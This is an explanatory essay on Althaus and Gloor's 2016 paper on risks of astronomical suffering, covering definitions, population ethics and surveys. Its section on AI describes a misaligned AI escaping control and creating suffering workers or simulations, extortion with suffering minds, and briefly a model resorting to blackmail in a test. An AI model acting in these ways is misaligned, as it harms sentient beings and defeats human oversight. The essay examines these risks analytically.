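# "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering": the 2016 Althaus and Gloor paper on s-risks

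## What the paper is and how it defines a suffering risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* is a web essay of about 4,000 words by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. It was first published in September 2016 on the website of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group that the essayist Brian Tomasik helped found. FRI was part of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) since March 2020. Althaus and Gloor argue that the future may contain suffering on an unprecedented scale, and that people who try to shape the far future mostly overlook this. They think reducing this risk is a plausible priority on many moral views, including some on which much else matters besides suffering.

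The essay is partly for members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Some members work on the long-term future because they reason that vastly more beings could live then than live now. Althaus and Gloor write from the perspective of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views, held by part of the movement, that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness.

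Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe four views that lead people to that priority. Prioritarians believe a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they put beings in the worst torment first. Others think making existing people happy is more important than creating new happy people. Some believe no amount of pleasure can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Others, drawing on ideas with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism, think happiness is only the absence of suffering, so extra pleasure has no value of its own. These views affect how much a person would give up to prevent astronomical suffering, but someone can think such suffering is bad without holding any of them.

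### Existential risk and what it leaves out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk (x-risk) in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes both an asteroid impact that kills everyone and a civilisation that survives for a billion years as a torture state. Althaus and Gloor call this unfortunate, because a single term covers both an empty universe and a universe full of misery, which is much worse according to many value systems.

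Althaus and Gloor add that people often forget the second half of Bostrom's definition and say "existential risk" when they mean extinction risk, the narrower danger that humanity dies out. One of their examples is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff in September 2016 described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". Sotala and Gloor found a similar gap in Bostrom's 2013 chart, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severely. The chart has a "hellish" severity beyond "terminal", but Bostrom listed no concrete outcomes under it. Sotala and Gloor filled in extended torture followed by death for a single person and "global hellscape" for the world as a whole.

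The worry predates the 2016 paper. In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" in an essay they date to 2013. Tomasik wrote the first version of that essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), in December 2011 and revised it several times up to October 2013, hence the two dates. He described ways space colonisation could multiply suffering, such as wild animals on terraformed planets, simulations with sentient inhabitants, and programs that suffer while they do useful work. He put the chance that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70%, without counting happiness. Even so, he advised against fighting colonisation and preferred a bargain in which the people who want to settle space go ahead and, in return, take more care to prevent suffering.

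Tomasik had already described the scenarios and used most of the name. Althaus and Gloor grouped the scenarios into a general class of risk, defined it, and gave it a short label, "s-risk", that people could set beside "x-risk" when deciding what to work on.

### The two definitions

Althaus and Gloor defined suffering risks in 2016 as events that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor kept that wording a year later and added that the suffering must be severe.

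The text now online has a different test. The events must bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the probability-weighted amount of suffering in the future, counting only the part that our actions can influence, since the part we can't influence might be far larger. Applying this test requires a forecast, while the old one required a rough estimate of how much suffering has occurred on Earth.

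The essay's current online text is not a reliable guide to what it said in 2016. The page is marked "First published: Sep. 2016" and "Last edited: August 2019", but it calls the organisation the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a name adopted in March 2020. The definition probably also changed years after publication. At the end of 2018 the EAF was only considering a new one, and in the winter of 2019–20, around the time of its research agenda, one of its researchers still described the matter as under deliberation. The new wording was announced under the name CLR, so the announcements are no earlier than March 2020. By 2022 Gloor was telling people that the old definition was out of date.

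The revision changed more than one sentence. A bibliographic catalogue lists the paper as Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, with a summary in which space colonisation may produce "astronomical quantities of suffering". The current page has "cosmically significant amounts of suffering" instead.

### An s-risk that is not an x-risk

Althaus and Gloor show how the two categories come apart with an example. Suppose an event would create 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an x-risk. (Copies of the essay that lose the superscripts print the figures as 1025 and 1035, which makes nonsense of the example.)

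This scenario is not an x-risk, because it has one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Anyone who gives happiness and suffering roughly equal weight will think this civilisation has reached nearly all of its potential. Althaus and Gloor grant a weak exception in a footnote, since the future would be even better if the 10^25 unhappy beings were happy too.

This scenario counts as an s-risk under the 2016 definition because it would involve enormously more suffering than human history has. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support about 10^25 minds, whereas only about 10^11 humans have ever lived. There is some doubt if the comparison includes the insects of the last few hundred million years, because nobody knows how to total their suffering, if they have any.

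Tobias Baumann, another writer on s-risks, laid out all four combinations in a table:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **X-risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an x-risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

A suffering subroutine is a process that can suffer and runs inside a larger computer system. A flourishing civilisation might run huge numbers of these processes because they are useful, without losing anything it regards as its potential.

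But this depends on what counts as "potential". Someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will say that this civilisation has failed to reach its potential. For that person, every s-risk is also an x-risk, and the lower left cell is empty. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, where the idea circulated early, classes s-risks as x-risks based on Bostrom's wording.

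Sotala and Gloor divide bad outcomes into finer categories. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a large enough fraction of the population suffers hellishly at some point in time to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", more people at some point have mostly unhappy lives than have mostly happy ones. A net suffering outcome is "pan-generational" if the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones among everybody who will ever live. The 10^25 beings make an astronomical suffering outcome if their misery is bad enough, but their number is ten orders of magnitude too small for a net suffering outcome. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically, might accept their suffering because everything else outweighs it.

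### Why the wording changed

When the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) set up a grant-making fund in November 2018, it described the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. A commenter on the foundation's post *Launching the EAF Fund* quoted the example, said that such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome", and asked whether the fund's managers would consider human extinction benign by comparison. One manager replied that they personally held that view and that a fellow manager held the opposite one. Neither view would decide the grants, because the fund meant to avoid anything that was slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The foundation changed the mission to "the worst s-risks". The manager also suggested a narrower definition that would cover only the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering.

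The commenter had quoted an older version of the example, in which the event *leads to* a future with 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy individuals, so preventing the event would also prevent the happy ones from existing. In the current text, the happy beings exist either way and the event only adds the unhappy ones, so almost anyone would want to prevent it.

Another reader raised a similar objection with a scenario out of 1950s science fiction, in which humanity settles a great many planets and makes each one roughly a copy of Earth. Life is no worse for anyone than it is today, but total suffering vastly exceeds everything in Earth's history, so the scenario is an s-risk under the old definition.

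Gloor has given two reasons for the change. First, the old definition counts a galaxy-wide utopia as an s-risk if its inhabitants occasionally get headaches. Calling it an s-risk suggests that one ought to prevent the entire scenario, though he says nobody intended that implication. Second, if the term covers cases that even strongly suffering-focused people would not bother to work on, others may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant.

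### The moving baseline

The new definition disposes of the headaches. It also unsettles the essay's own example, which Althaus and Gloor kept. Whether 10^25 unhappy beings are a significant amount now depends on a baseline that they do not supply. If expected future suffering is equivalent to 10^30 such lives, the event adds one part in 100,000, and it is hard to see how that could count as significant. If the baseline is 10^26, the same event adds a tenth, and it probably does count. (There is no threshold for "significant" either.)

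A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's fund post asked the more basic question of what one compares with the baseline. Let S be the suffering that an event would cause and p its probability. Let R be the expected suffering from everything else, assumed to be the same whether or not the event happens. Expected future suffering is then X = pS + R.

Read literally, the definition seems to make an event an s-risk if its occurrence would raise expected suffering well above X. The rise is (S + R) − (pS + R), or (1 − p)S. If a terrible event has a probability of 99.9999999%, its occurrence raises expected suffering by only a billionth of S, because the forecast already included nearly all of it. This reading can't be the intended one, because it would exclude a catastrophe that is virtually certain.

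The commenter proposed two fixes. The first is to check whether S, the difference between the event happening and not happening, is significant relative to X. The near-certain catastrophe then passes, because its ratio is about S/(S + R), which is substantial unless other sources of suffering are much larger. The second is to leave the event out of its own baseline and compare S with R. The catastrophe passes this test too, and the commenter thought this version might be more intuitive.

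Even with both repairs, the definition has another odd consequence. Whether an event is an s-risk can depend on the probability of an unrelated event. Suppose event A would cause 10^25 units of suffering, and an unrelated event B would cause 10^32 but has a probability of one in a billion. B contributes 10^23 units to the baseline, R. If nothing else contributes, A is a hundred times larger than R, so it is an s-risk. Then new evidence raises the probability of B to one in a hundred. B now contributes 10^30 units, and A is only one part in 100,000 of the baseline, so it is no longer an s-risk.

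A defender of the definition has since suggested comparing sources by probability times magnitude and severity, in effect pS against R. This also handles the near-certain catastrophe. But if A has a 50% chance of happening and B again has a one-in-a-billion chance, B scores 10^23 and A scores 5 × 10^24. B then looks minor, even though it would be ten million times worse if it happened. A's status also still depends on the odds of B. The same defender conceded that the definition would not survive much scrutiny and recommended it as a useful "pointer".

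That seems about right. The dependence on other events makes sense for setting priorities, because how much attention one danger deserves depends on what else might go wrong. But it is a poor way to classify events. The 2016 wording is better for that because it uses Earth's past suffering as its benchmark, which is hard to measure but doesn't change when forecasts do.

The old wording is still in use. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, explains s-risks by comparison with all the suffering on Earth so far, and includes mixed futures as long as they contain vast severe suffering. Others use the term more strictly. In a forum thread, *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, someone who had done research on reducing s-risks said they had no perfectly clear definition, but generally reserved the term for astronomical suffering that makes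 the value of the future negative. On that usage, the future with 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones is not an s-risk for anyone who weighs happiness and suffering equally.

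## Why the authors expect more future suffering than most people do

Althaus and Gloor think that, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, the future holds more expected happiness than expected suffering, and "plausibly quite a bit" more. Some notable effective altruists had told them privately that the ratio of happiness to suffering was about 1,000,000 to 1, but Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high.

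They add in a footnote that the median future is less likely to be good, because a few improbable but extremely happy futures account for most of the expected happiness. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 1% of possible futures contain 10,000 units of happiness and no suffering, while the other 99% contain one unit of happiness and two of suffering. Expected happiness is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 100.99, and expected suffering is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Expected happiness is therefore about 51 times expected suffering, even though 99% of the futures contain twice as much suffering as happiness.

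### Optimism and aversion

Althaus and Gloor first argue that people underestimate future suffering for psychological reasons. People tend to overestimate how likely good events are (optimism bias) and to believe what they would like to be true (wishful thinking). They also avoid the subject. Trying to prevent dystopias requires regularly thinking about enormous suffering, which is demotivating and can lead to depression, while working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest, since it might save one's own life and family, whereas the victims of an s-risk are far away in time and may have small or strange minds that evoke little empathy.

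Althaus and Gloor cite *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias* (Sharot, Riccardi and colleagues, 2007) on optimism bias. *The neuroscience of optimism* (Yong, 2009) describes the experiment. Eighteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and remembered past events or imagined future ones in response to cues such as "winning an award" or "the end of a relationship". They rated happy future events more positively than happy past ones, and imagined them happening sooner than unhappy ones. They also tended to picture the happy events through their own eyes and the unhappy ones from the outside. The amygdala and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex were more active when people imagined good future events than bad ones, and activity in the latter correlated with how optimistic a person was in general.

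The volunteers were imagining their own awards and breakups, which is far removed from a claim about galactic civilisations. Kotikalapudi, Dricu and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Structure and Optimism Bias*, are slightly more relevant because they separate optimism about oneself from optimism about other people and treat both as well established. But their participants were estimating whether passes would succeed in a soccer task.

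There is decent evidence that people are too optimistic about some things, and it would be a little surprising if the far future were an exception. The evidence doesn't show how large the error is, and people who have spent years reading about factory farms might be biased in the other direction.

### How an AI could cause suffering

In 2016, people discussing smarter-than-human AI usually considered two outcomes, utopia and extinction. Althaus and Gloor point out that an AI indifferent to suffering would still need to build things, perhaps including worker robots, factories, machinery for settling space, and supercomputers that simulate ancestral Earths for research. If some of these contained minds that suffer, the AI would accept any amount of suffering for the slightest benefit to its goals. Settling space helps with almost any goal because it brings more resources. Even if only a small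 share of those resources went to uses that involve suffering, the total suffering would be enormous.

Sotala and Gloor explain why suffering might be useful to such an AI. Pain guides animals' behaviour, and its evolution suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that designs workers might arrive at the same solution. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses (fear makes an animal flee), while positive ones encourage open-ended activities such as play, which build up skills and relationships. An AI that runs a command economy needs workers who react correctly when something goes wrong, but it may have little use for workers who accumulate resources of their own. It might therefore build minds that feel distress and hardly any joy.

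Simulations could also cause suffering. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are, which would repeat all the suffering of wild animals.

An AI that is not entirely indifferent to suffering could still cause it. One that cares only about humans could ignore the suffering of all other minds. Even a classical utilitarian AI might use suffering subroutines in its colonisation robots if a kinder design took longer to develop, because by one of Bostrom's estimates each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor also worry about an AI that gets human values almost right. They recall that people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause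 "improper" dreams. They think an AI that gave such values too much weight could produce more suffering than one whose goals were unrelated to ours.

In all of these cases suffering is a by-product. In extortion it is the point. If a ruthless party is in conflict with a compassionate one, it can threaten to create suffering minds unless the other side gives in. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, a later introduction from CLR, calls risks of intentional harm "agential" and those from by-products "incidental". (CLR has since worked on malicious AI personas, a route that the 2016 paper does not develop.)

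Sotala and Gloor conclude that s-risks are "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". The claim about severity is easy to accept, at least on the many moral views that allow for fates worse than death. The claim about probability is much weaker, because they describe several plausible routes to s-risks but don't estimate the probability of either s-risks or extinction.

### Whether artificial minds can suffer

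Most of these routes require machines that can suffer, and Sotala and Gloor call this possibility "a major question mark". If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI will probably create huge numbers of sufferers as a side effect. If suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, sufferers may be rare.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The experts' median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% probability that someone will have created one by 2100. Of the 52 who answered a question about the welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, 20% expected it to be negative on balance, and most expected it to be roughly neutral or positive. Caviola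 and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds likely or important. The welfare question is also a poor guide to s-risks, because it covers only the first decade and because welfare can be positive on balance while billions of minds suffer.

Researchers have since looked for something like pleasure and pain in existing language models. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three 2026 studies of "functional" valence, meaning internal states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model consciously feels anything.

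- Researchers at Anthropic extracted internal representations of 171 emotions from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension along which these differed correlated strongly (r = 0.81) with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.
- A second group showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models.
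- A third group used rewards and penalties to train a small model to navigate a maze. They found an internal direction that tracked success and failure, even on unrelated problems such as maths questions.

Williams accepts that all three groups found internal states that come in positive and negative forms, vary in strength and respond systematically to circumstances. But preferences, beliefs about what is valuable, and a model's representation of the feelings of a character it is playing would also fit this description. Unpleasant feelings should also motivate a system to escape from whatever causes them, and the evidence that these states do so is weak. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it did so less when the Anthropic researchers artificially strengthened either "happy" or "sad".

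Two other papers from 2026 leave the question just as open. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* reports that several models deny being sentient, and that classifiers designed to detect untruthful answers gave no sign that the denials were false. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* traces how a language model chooses between options labelled with pain and pleasure, and lists ways to explain the choices without consciousness, such as learned associations between words.

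*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that today's AI systems feel nothing. A situation can feel good or bad only to something with a drive of its own, it argues, and a language model has no precarious supply of resources that a prompt could threaten. This may well be right about chatbots, but it is less reassuring about the machines Althaus and Gloor have in mind, because a robot that has to keep itself running on a distant planet does have supplies to lose. Their argument requires only that some future system be capable of suffering, which this research does not rule out.

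### Many small chances

Althaus and Gloor admit that all of this is speculative, but they argue that their prediction is disjunctive, meaning it comes true if *any* of the routes leads to astronomical suffering, including routes nobody has thought of yet. If there were ten independent scenarios, each with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one happens would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

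But if the scenarios are perfectly correlated, so that either all happen or none do, the chance is still only 2%. The real scenarios are partly correlated, because most of them share the premise that artificial minds can suffer. Suppose that premise has a 10% chance of being true, and each scenario has a 20% chance if the premise is true and no chance otherwise. Each scenario still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now about 9%. Adding more scenarios can't raise the total above 10%.

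Althaus and Gloor also warn that people are bad at judging how likely disjunctions are. They cite *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1993), in which people read short descriptions of cases and ranked seven categories by how likely each case was to belong to them. Some categories contained others, as "South America" contains "Brazil". A narrower category can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it, but people still ranked some narrower categories higher.

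One group ranked the categories by probability and another by willingness to bet, and the pattern is a mistake in both cases. A third group ranked them by what they would predict, and a fourth by how suitable each category seemed. The pattern isn't a mistake in those two groups, since "Brazil" is a more informative prediction than "South America". It was equally common in all four groups, which Bar-Hillel and Neter take as evidence that people judge probability by resemblance, or how well a description matches their picture of a category.

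Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, tested statements of the form "A or B", which are closer than "South America" to a list of ways in which AI could go wrong. They found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts, and that this isn't because they misread "or". People seemed to be averaging the two probabilities. Someone who averaged ten chances of 2% would get 2%, the kind of underestimate that worries Althaus and Gloor.

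The opposite mistake, overestimating the probability of a conjunction, is just as relevant. Each scenario is a conjunction of assumptions: somebody builds a very powerful AI, it escapes control, it finds a use for minds that can suffer, it creates them, and it spreads through space. If each of these five steps has a probability of 50% given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 3%. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people sometimes judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, because the extra detail makes it more representative. So a reader might overestimate the probability of each scenario and still underestimate the chance that at least one occurs, and the experiments don't show which error is bigger.

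### Doubt about the model

As the last of their four reasons, Althaus and Gloor argue that anyone who takes seriously unknown unknowns, or the possibility that their whole model of the future is wrong, can't be confident in a ratio as extreme as 1,000,000 to 1.

A small amount of doubt makes a large difference to the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a model with a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and 1% credence in a model with equal amounts. If happiness and suffering add up to the same total in both models, expected happiness is about 99.5% of that total and expected suffering about 0.5%. The ratio falls from 1,000,000:1 to about 200:1.

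This is a good argument against the figure of a million, and probably the best of the four. But 200 to 1 is still very favourable for anyone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. More doubt of the same kind could not make the ratio unfavourable, because even complete certainty in the second model gives only 1 to 1. Expected suffering can exceed expected happiness only if one gives some credence to models where suffering predominates.

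The result also depends on assuming that both futures are the same size. If the future with equal amounts is a thousand times smaller, the ratio stays at about 165,000 to 1. An optimist might expect this difference in size, because a civilisation that deliberately fills the universe with happy minds would contain far more experience than one that creates minds by accident.

### The symmetry objection

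Nearly everything above seems to apply equally to happiness. An indifferent AI might build subroutines that enjoy their work. Evolution, which Althaus and Gloor cite as an indifferent process that produced vast misery, also produced pleasure. If accidents are as likely to create pleasure as misery, a long list of possible accidents is no reason to expect more suffering than happiness.

Althaus and Gloor concede the basic point in their tenth footnote and give two replies. One is that people who give suffering at least somewhat more weight will probably still find that the risks from indifferent processes outweigh the benefits. That is true, but it concerns values and doesn't make suffering more likely.

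Their other reply is that what people value is complex and fragile. Few possible arrangements of matter would be something we value highly, and arguably many more would involve strong suffering, so an accident is more likely to produce suffering than something we value highly. They illustrate this with a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical mind that forms briefly out of random fluctuations. Many people might care a lot if such a brain were in agony, but they wouldn't care much whether it had a few seconds of intense happiness, because that happiness wouldn't be part of a life or satisfy any lasting preferences.

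An AI builds what is useful rather than picking arrangements of matter at random, so whether it creates more pain or pleasure depends on which is more useful for its purposes. Counting arrangements doesn't settle that. Fredrickson's hypothesis is at least relevant evidence, but it is a weak basis for predicting how a superintelligence would design its workers. Some philosophers also think minds could run on "gradients of bliss", with varying degrees of pleasure instead of pleasure and pain. Tomasik discusses this idea in Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* and says he is very confused about why animals have both. He doubts that our robot descendants would adopt such a design out of altruism, even if it were possible.

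Second, the Boltzmann brain example concerns how much people care about happiness rather than how much of it there is. A classical utilitarian counts a few seconds of disconnected bliss in full, so for them the footnote doesn't show that pleasure is a smaller target than pain.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Althaus and Gloor thank for helping to identify s-risks, considered pleasure and pain that someone creates on purpose rather than by accident. His 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* introduced the words "hedonium" for matter optimised to produce pleasure and "dolorium" for matter optimised to produce pain. In Knutsson's (2017) restatement of the argument, H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule of energy, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium yields per joule. Shulman expects H to equal D unless there is a reason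 to think otherwise.

If H equals D, the balance depends on how much hedonium and dolorium get built. Many people want happiness for its own sake, and few want suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that even a weak bias towards benevolence could therefore tip the total towards happiness, unless a single uncompassionate power controls everything and prevents anyone from making hedonium. But they note that the same technology makes *astronomical* suffering more likely, because someone could extort those who care about suffering by making dolorium or threatening to. Shulman's argument is therefore consistent with what Althaus and Gloor concede about the overall balance, but s-risks could still be substantial.

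Knutsson doubts that the equation means anything yet. Suppose someone asked whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could answer without knowing what one fearon is, and Knutsson thinks units of pleasure and pain are similarly undefined. H and D also leave out the cost of developing the hardware, and dolorium might be cheaper or easier to develop. Nor do they measure intensity, so the totals per joule could be equal even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. Magnus Vinding goes further in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, where he points out that on the Epicurean view of happiness, there is no extreme pleasure to set against extreme suffering.

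Knutsson's complaint about units applies not only to Shulman but to any ratio of happiness to suffering, because a ratio needs a common unit whether it is a million to one or just greater than one. Althaus and Gloor partly acknowledge this when they say such estimates involve subjective judgment and are meaningless without a stated exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

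## Why the authors make reducing suffering risks a priority

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a future that humanity can have only if it survives. A few tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards. Others contain vast happiness and some serious suffering, like Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. The bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. People who work against extinction buy more tickets, but they often don't change the futures on them. Althaus and Gloor would like people with suffering-focused values to work on improving those futures instead, so that fewer of them are terrible.

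### The exchange-rate test

Whether a ticket is worth having depends partly on a person's normative exchange rate, the number of units of happiness their values require to counterbalance one unit of suffering. According to Althaus and Gloor, preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is greater than that person's exchange rate.

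Suppose two people both expect the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. One has an exchange rate of 10, so they count each unit of suffering as −10. For them, 100 units of happiness and one of suffering are worth 100 − 10 = 90, and preventing extinction is good. The other has an exchange rate of 1,000 and gets 100 − 1,000 = −900, so for them preventing extinction is bad.

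Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, compares the same two quantities, calling them the "N-ratio" (normative) and the "E-ratio" (expected). Baumann has described an equivalent version that puts suffering first in both ratios and multiplies them. An expected happiness-to-suffering ratio of 100 becomes a suffering-to-happiness ratio of 1/100, so the first person's product is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 and the second's is 1,000 × 1/100 = 10. The product is greater than 1 exactly when the exchange rate is greater than the expected happiness-to-suffering ratio.

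A person may not have a single exchange rate between suffering and happiness. Althaus imagines someone who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. The test depends on the rate for the kinds of suffering and happiness that the future is likely to contain, and few people have thought about that rate.

### What exchange rates people report

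Althaus proposed directly asking people questions such as how many people would have to live in a utopia to make up for 100 others in extreme suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues later reported nine experiments on related questions, with 5,776 participants in total.

In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. A second group said what share of each person's life would have to be happy, and their average answer was 75%.

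Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so Caviola and colleagues gave 356 new participants a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). They also varied whether the happiness and suffering were mild or extreme.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
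| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 to 1 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 to 1 |

People required more happiness than suffering in all four conditions, even where the scale made the two equally intense. But Bruers, who reviewed the study in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, thinks Caviola and colleagues concluded too quickly that people give suffering more weight. Bruers suspects that the question's framing biased the answers and suggests asking it in reverse.

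Framing affects the answers. One change of wording that should have made no difference raised the median ratio from 3 or 4 to 8.5. And when 172 people in a pilot study considered pressing a button to *create* a world with 10 people who generally suffer, the median participant wanted 1,000 happy people in it, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the expected ratio is also 100 to 1, preventing extinction is clearly good at an exchange rate of 3 but neutral at 100. So the surveys support giving suffering some extra weight, but they don't show which side of the test most people are on.

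Vinding draws a stronger conclusion in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. He argues that, to most people, each additional miserable life seems as bad as the one before, while additional happy lives matter less and less. If that's right, the exchange rate rises with the size of the population, and we can infer little about a galaxy from a rate of 3 for a world of 1,000 people. But participants also thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the *average* welfare. It would be odd to base a policy for the far future on intuitions like this without much more reflection.

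### Whether preventing extinction does good

The test assumes that a universe without humanity contains nothing good or bad, and that work to prevent extinction changes only whether there is a future, not what it is like. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) drops both assumptions and concludes that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

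Althaus and Gloor first extrapolated from today's world and got no clear answer. In their model, spreading humans and animals through space is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals much more weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then considered what future people will want. Their preferences could match the ones we would have after careful reflection, be unrelated to them, or be the exact opposite. Exactly opposite preferences are very unlikely, so what future people do on purpose should be good on balance. Unrelated preferences could still do enormous harm through side effects. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a little benevolence could outweigh this harm, because minds designed for happiness would produce much more welfare from the same resources than minds designed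 for work.

Their other arguments should matter even to pessimists. If humanity dies out, a new intelligent species, extraterrestrials or an AI that humans leave behind might settle space instead, probably with values further from ours. Suppose a human future is worth −900, as it was for the person with an exchange rate of 1,000. If extinction leaves a 50% chance that someone else creates a future worth −2,000, extinction is worth −1,000 and survival is slightly better. Efforts to reduce the risk of extinction also often promote international cooperation and prevent smaller catastrophes, which humanity might survive but rebuild from with worse values.

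DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the case is not robust. Someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. Artificial minds may be even harder to empathise with than animals. DiGiovanni also thinks that good futures may require many things to go right together, and that humans are more likely to spread suffering through space than to relieve it there.

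Gloor's 2018 analysis distinguishes between kinds of extinction risk, which seems more useful than judging them all together. A misaligned AI that killed everyone might colonise space itself, so preventing this replaces one chance of astronomical suffering with another. Gloor thinks work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is probably good even on suffering-focused views. He estimated an 80–90% chance that a large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war would only delay space colonisation. He leaned towards thinking that preventing such catastrophes slightly increases s-risks overall, but he wasn't confident, because a civilisation that had to rebuild might also be more dangerous.

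### Torture, pinpricks and consent

Much of this dispute is about values. A commenter on Baumann's explanation of s-risks described two worlds. In the first, 7 billion people suffer horrendous torture. In the second, an unimaginably large number of people enjoy lifelong bliss, except that each feels one pinprick. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so someone who adds up suffering and ignores happiness must prefer the first world, which seems crazy.

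I assume few people would accept that result, and it is a good objection to the suffering-only view. But the objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks a lifetime of bliss can outweigh a pinprick, or who thinks no number of pinpricks adds up to torture. Althaus and Gloor are appealing to a wider group, anyone who has preventing suffering as one strong concern among others, and these people can happily choose the second world.

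Views that let happiness outweigh any suffering have a similar problem, which DiGiovanni raised against Brauner and Grosse-Holz. They imply that a large population of blissful people is worse than a world with even more people in pure agony, as long as that world also has enough people with lives barely worth living to make its total higher. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Requiring more happiness to outweigh each unit of suffering doesn't avoid it, because one can add more of the barely good lives.

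Knutsson argues from the ethics of imposing risks on others rather than from totals. It can be right to endanger pedestrians by driving a little too fast to get a badly injured person to hospital, but it would be wrong to endanger them in the same way just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a gain that doesn't reduce anything bad a "pure benefit", and thinks it is especially hard to justify risking someone's extreme suffering for such a benefit without their consent.

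Settling space to create happy people looks like the second case. The people who would suffer in a bad future can't consent, and they probably aren't the people who would have been happy in a good one, so nobody gets a chance of happiness in return for the risk. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally use only measures that don't increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

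On this view, a favourable ratio of happiness to suffering isn't enough to justify the gamble. The argument is less persuasive when preventing extinction also saves billions of living people, because saving them prevents a harm and so isn't a pure benefit. Knutsson accepts that their deaths would matter as much as any other mass death, but argues that the survivors would still be putting later generations at risk for their own benefit.

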